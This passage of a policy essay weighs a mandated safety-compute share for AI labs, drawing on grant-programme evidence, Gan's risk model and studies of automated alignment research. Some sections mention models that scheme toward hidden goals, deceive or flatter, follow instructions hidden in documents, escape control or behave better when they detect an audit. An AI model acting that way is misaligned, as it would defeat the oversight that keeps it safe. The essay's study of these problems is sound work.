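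The grants seem to have worked by paying for prototypes. Oscilla Power, a Seattle company trying to generate electricity from ocean waves, won a Phase 1 grant in May 2011 and used it for engineering and tests. Six months later it raised $1.6 million from investors. Its chief executive told Howell that the test results had helped but the prestige of winning had not.

### First awards and later ones

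Phase 2 grants were more than six times as large, yet Howell found that they did much less. The evidence is weaker because each competition had too few Phase 2 applicants to use the same method, so Howell had to compare winners with losers more directly. But if officials picked the stronger companies, that comparison should make the grants look better than they are.

The programme's rules had deterred some of those companies. Almost 40 percent of Phase 1 winners never applied for Phase 2, and companies that had already raised venture capital were especially likely not to apply. To qualify, a company had to keep its original business strategy and could not be more than half owned by investors.

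Each earlier award also reduced the effect of a new Phase 1 award on patents by about 20 percent. If those reductions compound, a company's fourth award increases patents about half as much as its first.

In 2012 the Energy Department made 257 Phase 1 grants, which cost $38 million in total, and 111 Phase 2 grants, which cost $112 million. Brown and Howell calculate that the Phase 2 money could have paid for about 750 more Phase 1 grants and raised the programme's effect on patents about 2.5-fold. This assumes that the next 750 companies would have used the money as well as the winners did. Howell's finding that the officials' rankings did not predict success makes that assumption more believable.

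This evidence does not settle whether small companies should get a fixed share. Howell compared companies that won a grant with similar companies that didn't. Without the requirement, an agency could have given the same money to a university or a larger company, and Howell did not test whether that would have done more good.

### Why agencies paid

An agency gives up little by obeying either rule, because it has to spend its research budget on someone and can't keep the money it withholds from small companies. A lab, however, can earn revenue with the chips it withholds from its safety team. ELSI also had its own branch and staff at NIH, so it didn't have to compete with gene sequencing for every grant.

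The legal minimum probably mattered most in the long run. Watson began funding ELSI work before any law required it, and Congress made his commitment a legal requirement in 1993, the year he was replaced. The requirement covered NIH but not the Energy Department, which eventually closed its ELSI programme while NIH kept funding the work. The law may not be the only reason for this difference, since the Human Genome Project itself ended in 2003.

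SBIR also can make new awards only while its legal authority is in force. The Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025) describes how agencies suspended new awards after that authority expired on September 30, 2025. They could not resume until April 13, 2026, when President Trump signed a renewal that runs to 2031.

Even public agencies have spent less than their required share, either deliberately or through miscalculations in their own favour. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Small Business Research Programs* (2013) that eight of the eleven agencies did not consistently meet the SBIR requirement between 2006 and 2011. Some had improperly left programmes out of the research budget used to calculate the share, which reduced the amount they had to spend. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs*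 (2017) found that eight of the nine agencies with usable data met the requirement in 2015. GAO could not check the Department of Defense or the Environmental Protection Agency because neither had submitted the necessary figures. A statutory floor for AI labs would need similar repeated outside checks on the budget from which the share is calculated.

### Who chose the projects

The Air Force ran two kinds of SBIR competition under the same legal share. In its conventional competitions, it asked for something specific, such as a durable coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. After 2018 it also held open competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need.

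Howell, summarising this research in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, reports that winning an open competition made the military more likely to adopt a company's technology and led to more patents. Winning one also raised the chance of getting venture capital by 5.4 percentage points, according to a brief from the Cato Institute (2022). Winning a conventional competition had no measurable effect on any of these outcomes. Open competitions attracted newer companies, which explains part of the difference, but even companies that entered both kinds gained more from open awards.

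Some firms make a business of winning conventional awards. Between 2011 and 2020, 22 companies won at least 50 Phase 2 awards each. They made up less than 1 percent of the winners but received 10 percent of the Phase 2 money. Their defenders say they meet specialised needs that have no private market, which may be true of some military equipment. From the 2027 financial year, agencies must limit how many proposals a company can submit.

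In 2020, 68 percent of ELSI funding went to projects that researchers had proposed themselves. But NIH still decided which proposals to fund, and Dolan and colleagues suspect that a new review of the grants would find gaps in work critical of genome science. A lab whose research managers choose its safety projects might likewise fund very little work that could delay its next model.

### Who could use the results

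If an SBIR company's prototype works, the company can take the results to investors and doesn't need the Energy Department to change anything. But an ELSI researcher who finds that a genetic test could harm people has to persuade someone else to act, such as a legislature or the institute that paid for the research.

A lab's safety team is in a position much closer to the ELSI researcher's. If it discovers that a training method makes models deceptive, only the people who run the training can abandon that method. They work for the same company, so they could act on the finding as quickly as NIH changed its consent forms, but a delay would also hurt them. A safety share would therefore be more useful if the lab had agreed in advance which findings would stop a training run and who could stop it.

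### Whether good projects were waiting

The Energy Department turned down most Phase 1 applicants, and the rankings gave little reason to think that those it rejected were worse than those it funded. A larger share could probably have bought more of the same benefit.

ELSI had to build its field almost from nothing, and it still spends heavily on training, which received about $4 million, or 18 percent of its budget, in 2020. It also had time to grow. NIH's yearly ELSI spending took 26 years to increase twelvefold, from $1.57 million in 1990 to $18.9 million in 2016, without adjusting for inflation. A lab that tripled its compute every year and gave safety a constant share would increase its safety compute twelvefold in a little over two years, which is less time than most people take to finish a doctorate.

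## Whether more safety compute lowers risk

Researchers can examine decades of results from ELSI and the small-business programme. Safety compute at AI labs has almost no such record, so they have to calculate from assumptions how much a larger share would lower the risk of catastrophe. Gan does this for a single lab and finds a large benefit. The result depends on extra chips producing a good deal of extra safety knowledge, and evidence from 2026 supports that assumption much better for some problems than for others.

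### Gan's model, step by step

The model starts at Automated Coder and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. At full speed this takes 18 months. Over that time capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 at a pace of

d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × (*x* × *K*)^ε

Here *K* is the lab's total compute, which doubles every six months, and *x* is the share that goes to capability research. The exponent ε measures how strongly the pace responds to compute. Gan sets it to ½, so halving *x* cuts the pace to about 71 percent of its previous value. φ(*F*) is how productive a model of capability *F* is as a researcher, and it rises tenfold between the start and the end.

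Cutting a lab's capability share causes a shorter delay if the lab's compute is growing. A lab that halved its share would finish in 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1 months. If its compute stayed constant, the delay would be 7.5 months.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which grows each month by σ × (½ + ½√(*s*/5)), where *s* is the safety share in percent and σ is about 0.086. At the starting share of 5 percent, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, for example because the lab learns from models it already runs. The other half has diminishing returns, so a lab must quadruple its safety share to double that half. A month of work at the starting share cuts every later hazard by about 8 percent.

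The hazard has two parts. State risk builds up as long as the lab runs models of a given capability, because each month gives them more chances to escape control. Step risk comes with each gain in capability, however slowly the lab makes it. Gan adds the two and multiplies the sum by e^(−*S*), so knowledge reduces both risks by the same proportion. Summing the result over the period gives the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

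Under these assumptions, even the small starting share lowers the hazard substantially. After 18 months at 5 percent, *S* is about 1.55, which makes the hazard 79 percent lower than it would be without any of that knowledge.

### Constant and front-loaded shares

In the main comparison, Gan limits customers' losses to 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would receive over the 18 months. Within that limit, the lab can raise safety's share of compute from 5 percent to a constant 14.8 percent, which cuts the customers' share from 45 to 35.2 percent. Customers lose 22 percent of their compute but 11.5 percent of its value, because Gan assumes diminishing returns for them too. The lab learns roughly 36 percent faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent.

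The lab can do better at the same cost by starting with a high share and cutting it later. The table gives the probability of catastrophe for three levels of risk at full speed.

| Safety share | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% | Full-speed risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% | 25% | 10% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% | 16.3% | 6.3% |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% | 51.0% | 13.8% | 5.3% |

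A much simpler schedule gets most of the extra benefit. If the lab devotes 25.8 percent to safety until *F* reaches 0.3 and 5 percent after that, the risk falls from 75 to 52.1 percent.

Front-loaded safety spending gives the lab about a year to build knowledge before most of the danger arrives. Gan's formula for the arrival dates puts *F* = 0.3 at about month 12 and *F* = 0.5 at about month 15, and three quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the second half of capability development, which is the last three months. Early safety compute also takes less away from customers, since the lab has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them at that stage.

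The AI Futures Project's safety floor and ptd's share instead rise over time. Regulators have a good reason to start low if they can't yet tell safety research from capability research, but in Gan's model they lose some of the most valuable months while they learn to tell them apart.

The advice to front-load safety compute is less certain than the benefit of a larger share. Gan's baseline assumes that, at a given share, the lab learns as much from a month of safety research at the start as at the end, even though by the end it has eight times as many chips and far better models to help. The advice could reverse only if safety research became more than three times as productive over the period, but that could easily happen if AI takes over much of the research.

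Whether the chips should come from customers or capability research also depends on how the lab divides its compute. When capability research uses half of it, taking chips from customers removes more hazard for each unit of service they lose. Once capability research uses more than about 64 percent, it becomes the better source, because each percentage point taken from it then causes less delay. Anthropic may be above that threshold, since serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. Gan concludes that, on those figures, Anthropic should get its extra safety compute by slowing capability work.

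### Scenario inputs, not estimates

None of these percentages is an estimate of the real risk. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project's worked example, along with the 40 percent that the group hoped risk assessments could achieve. Gan treats that 40 percent as the result of an initial 12-month pause during which safety research continues, and sets σ to match.

That choice makes the model assume that safety research is productive. The AI Futures Project's system would also lower risk in ways other than research, so crediting the whole improvement to a year of learning is generous. If the pause lowered the risk only to 50 percent, a constant share would leave the risk at 62.9 percent instead of 57.7 percent.

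Gan also changes how safety research works while keeping the underlying danger the same. The next table compares full speed with a constant safety share of 14.5 percent, the highest the lab can afford among the shares Gan tests in half-point steps. The last column is calculated from the two risks.

| Safety research | Risk at full speed | Risk with a 14.5% share | Cut in cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
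| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% | 37% |
| 1.5 times as productive | 51.1% | 30.7% | 49% |
| Half as productive | 93.5% | 88.4% | 21% |
| A quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% | 12% |
| Knowledge from the start loses half its value by the end | 87.4% | 77.1% | 29% |
| Learning also grows with the lab's total compute | 59.2% | 35.2% | 52% |

The full-speed risk changes because productivity also affects how much the lab learns from its original 5 percent share. At a quarter of the baseline productivity, nearly tripling the safety share to a seventh of the lab's compute lowers the risk by barely one percentage point, and disaster remains almost certain.

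Slowing capability research does not easily substitute for more safety compute. In Gan's model, once productivity falls below about a sixth of the baseline, the slowdown adds danger because the lab spends longer with risky systems and learns little in the meantime.

### Committing before anyone knows

A government that sets a share now doesn't know which row of that table describes the world. To measure how much this matters, Gan builds 13 versions of the model and looks for one constant split that stays within the customers' budget in all of them. Gan then compares it with the best constant split for each version, which someone who knew how safety research works would choose. The regret is the extra risk from choosing without that knowledge.

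In ten of the versions, safety research does not advance capability, and regret at the baseline budget never exceeds 0.15 percentage points. Regret is this small because the productivity of safety research doesn't affect how much service customers lose or when new capabilities arrive. The lab can therefore spare the same share of compute however productive the research is, and it does best by using nearly all of that share.

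The regret rises to as much as 5.9 points when safety work also advances capability. Gan represents this spillover by counting each unit of safety compute as a fifth of a unit of capability research. Better models then reach customers sooner, which makes up for part of what they lost. A government that had known about the spillover could therefore have set a larger safety share.

Most of the regret is therefore a missed opportunity. At the same 14.5 percent share, the spillover raises the risk from 58.1 percent to 58.7 percent. A lab that classified ordinary capability research as safety would have a larger spillover, which could raise the risk further.

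The risk can be high even when the regret is small. In one version, the danger continues at full strength after the 18 months, and the committed share leaves the risk at 99 percent. All 13 versions also assume that half of the learning at the starting share needs dedicated compute, so they leave out an important uncertainty. If only a tenth needed it, raising the share from 5 to 14.8 percent would speed up learning by about 7 percent instead of 36.

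### Chips, people, ideas and models

Some safety teams have lacked compute. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the Superalignment team's requests for more. The AI Futures Project points out that some research agendas need a great deal of compute, either for experiments in advance or for monitoring models as they run.

Researchers also report a shortage of people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study, that alignment is "bottlenecked by human researchers" and that they have far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. If so, ideas aren't the main shortage either, at least at that lab.

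Leaders of groups working on existential risk broadly agreed in 2026 that the field lacked talent more than money. Plenty of junior researchers want to enter it, but organisations have too few senior people to supervise them. A lab can't add experienced supervisors to a team as quickly as chips, which it can increase tenfold in a week.

Lack of access to the strongest models also limits safety research, mostly for outsiders. NVIDIA's gift of computing to British researchers, for example, doesn't by itself let them study an unreleased model.

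These shortages interact, because a researcher with 1,000 chips and no time to design experiments gains little from another 1,000. A compute target therefore works best if something else can supply the labour, as AI agents may be starting to do.

### When AI does the research

Wen and colleagues tested agents on a problem that resembles humans supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A small, weak model labels examples, and a stronger model is trained on those imperfect labels. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than the weak one, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

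Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems. But another of the agents' leading methods, tried on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, produced an improvement too small to distinguish from noise. The team suspects they applied it badly. Even so, knowledge loses value when methods fail in this way on stronger models.

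In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the broader task of training ten common failures out of small open models. The failures included deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. The agents had to improve several safety benchmarks at once without damaging each model's general abilities.

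The agents' best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. The leading method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On the seven failures the researchers worked on, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average.

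That comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a lab could run an agent for about 37 hours for the price of one hour of a researcher's work.

This is the best argument that compute will matter more. If agents can do the work of scarce researchers, chips can supply labour as well as run experiments, and a lab that reserves no chips for safety will have few agents working on it. Gan's version in which learning grows with the lab's total compute would then be more accurate than the baseline, and reserving the same share of compute for safety would reduce the hazard by more.

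But Chen and colleagues' experiments used little compute. Each method could train for up to about half an hour on one chip, so all 1,601 methods needed at most about 800 chip-hours of training. A hundred chips could do that in a working day, although running the agents and testing the methods took additional compute. A frontier lab doesn't need to set aside a fifth of its compute for research on this scale.

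Harder safety problems may need far more compute. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when an AI works on a task for days, so researchers would need many long runs to observe them. These runs would also make safety research slower than capability research, which usually gets quicker feedback.

Adding agents doesn't necessarily add ideas, either. Wen and colleagues found that agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches, and that giving each one a different starting point produced better results. Chen and colleagues found no such benefit from assigning agents different human ideas. A lab that gave its agents ten times as much compute might just get more variations on one method.

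### Problems that more research may not solve

The agents in both studies had scores to improve. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute are more worried about research in which nobody can reliably score the answer. They set aside the possibility that the research agents might sabotage the work, and worry that well-behaved agents could still convince a lab that a dangerous model is safe.

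Before using a new model, the lab has to judge how likely the model is to be scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. The lab can't safely test this by giving the model a chance to cause a catastrophe, so it has to interpret indirect evidence such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and measurements of the model's internal state. People may make systematic mistakes when judging such questions, and agents that learn from human approval can learn the same mistakes.

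Combining the evidence is also hard. Suppose a lab runs five tests, each with a 10 percent chance of missing a scheming model. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. But if there is a 5 percent chance that they share a false assumption that makes them all miss it, the overall chance of a miss is at least 5 percent, and another 50 tests built on that assumption wouldn't bring it below 5 percent.

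Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to make such errors harder to find. Agents that share the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes, and training on human feedback favours mistakes that reviewers don't notice. Agents can also fail in ways that people wouldn't think to check for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

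In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose a bad result, but in alignment the lab may deploy a dangerous system before that happens. Gan's model leaves this problem out because its stock of knowledge can be small or lose value but can never be false. In a real lab, a lot of mistaken research could raise confidence without lowering the hazard, and the lab might then move faster than it would have with no research.

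The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues cite this argument, and they chose failures that benchmarks can measure in part to avoid the problem. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. More chips should help a lab fix failures it can already measure, but they help much less in deciding what to measure or whether to believe the answer. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways forward: training agents on easier tasks and hoping the skill carries over, or breaking hard judgements into parts that people can check. Neither is ready, and both will need experiments as well as better theory.

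### Measures to publish beside a share

A safety compute share measures only the chips used for safety work, so a lab should also publish some evidence of results. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", and every available measure has a serious weakness.

Benchmark scores are the easiest results to publish. A lab could report how much of the gap to a perfect score its new methods close, using tests that its researchers haven't seen. But benchmarks cover only known failures, and many of the scores rise as models become more capable. Chen and colleagues found that gains on a single benchmark didn't carry over to other tests, so a lab could report impressive progress on a narrow skill.

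Automated audits are harder to prepare for. Petri, for example, has an AI converse with a model and try to draw out bad behaviour. But a model that recognises an audit may behave better than usual, and an audit loses its independence once a lab trains against it. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65 percent of the safety gap, close to the released model's 72 percent. Those results were measured with Petri, whose scores Sonnet 5 had been optimising for, so they are weaker evidence than a score on an unseen test.

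A lab could retest last year's safety methods on this year's strongest model and report how many still work. This would directly check whether safety knowledge stays useful as models improve. But the results would arrive late, outsiders couldn't repeat the tests without access to the model, and the lab might retest only the methods it expected to pass.

Counts of real incidents avoid the artificiality of tests, but they depend on how well the lab monitors its agents. Suppose the agents' rule violations fall from 100 a month to 50, while better monitoring raises the share the lab catches from 20 to 60 percent. The lab would report 30 incidents instead of 20 and appear to be getting worse. The rarest and most dangerous failures might not appear in the count until it was too late to prevent serious harm.

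Gan's model requires a more direct measure of how much a particular piece of safety work lowers the hazard. Independent assessors could estimate the risk before and after a lab adopts a new method. Their estimates would be as hard to check as the estimates a risk ceiling relies on, and the AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure assessors to find their models safe.

Finally, a lab could list what it did differently because of its safety research, such as stopping a training run or delaying a model. ELSI had little power to change decisions like these in genetics. The list would show whether anyone at the lab acts on the safety team's findings. But the lab could fill it with trivial changes, and a short list might mean either that the team found nothing wrong or that managers ignored its findings.
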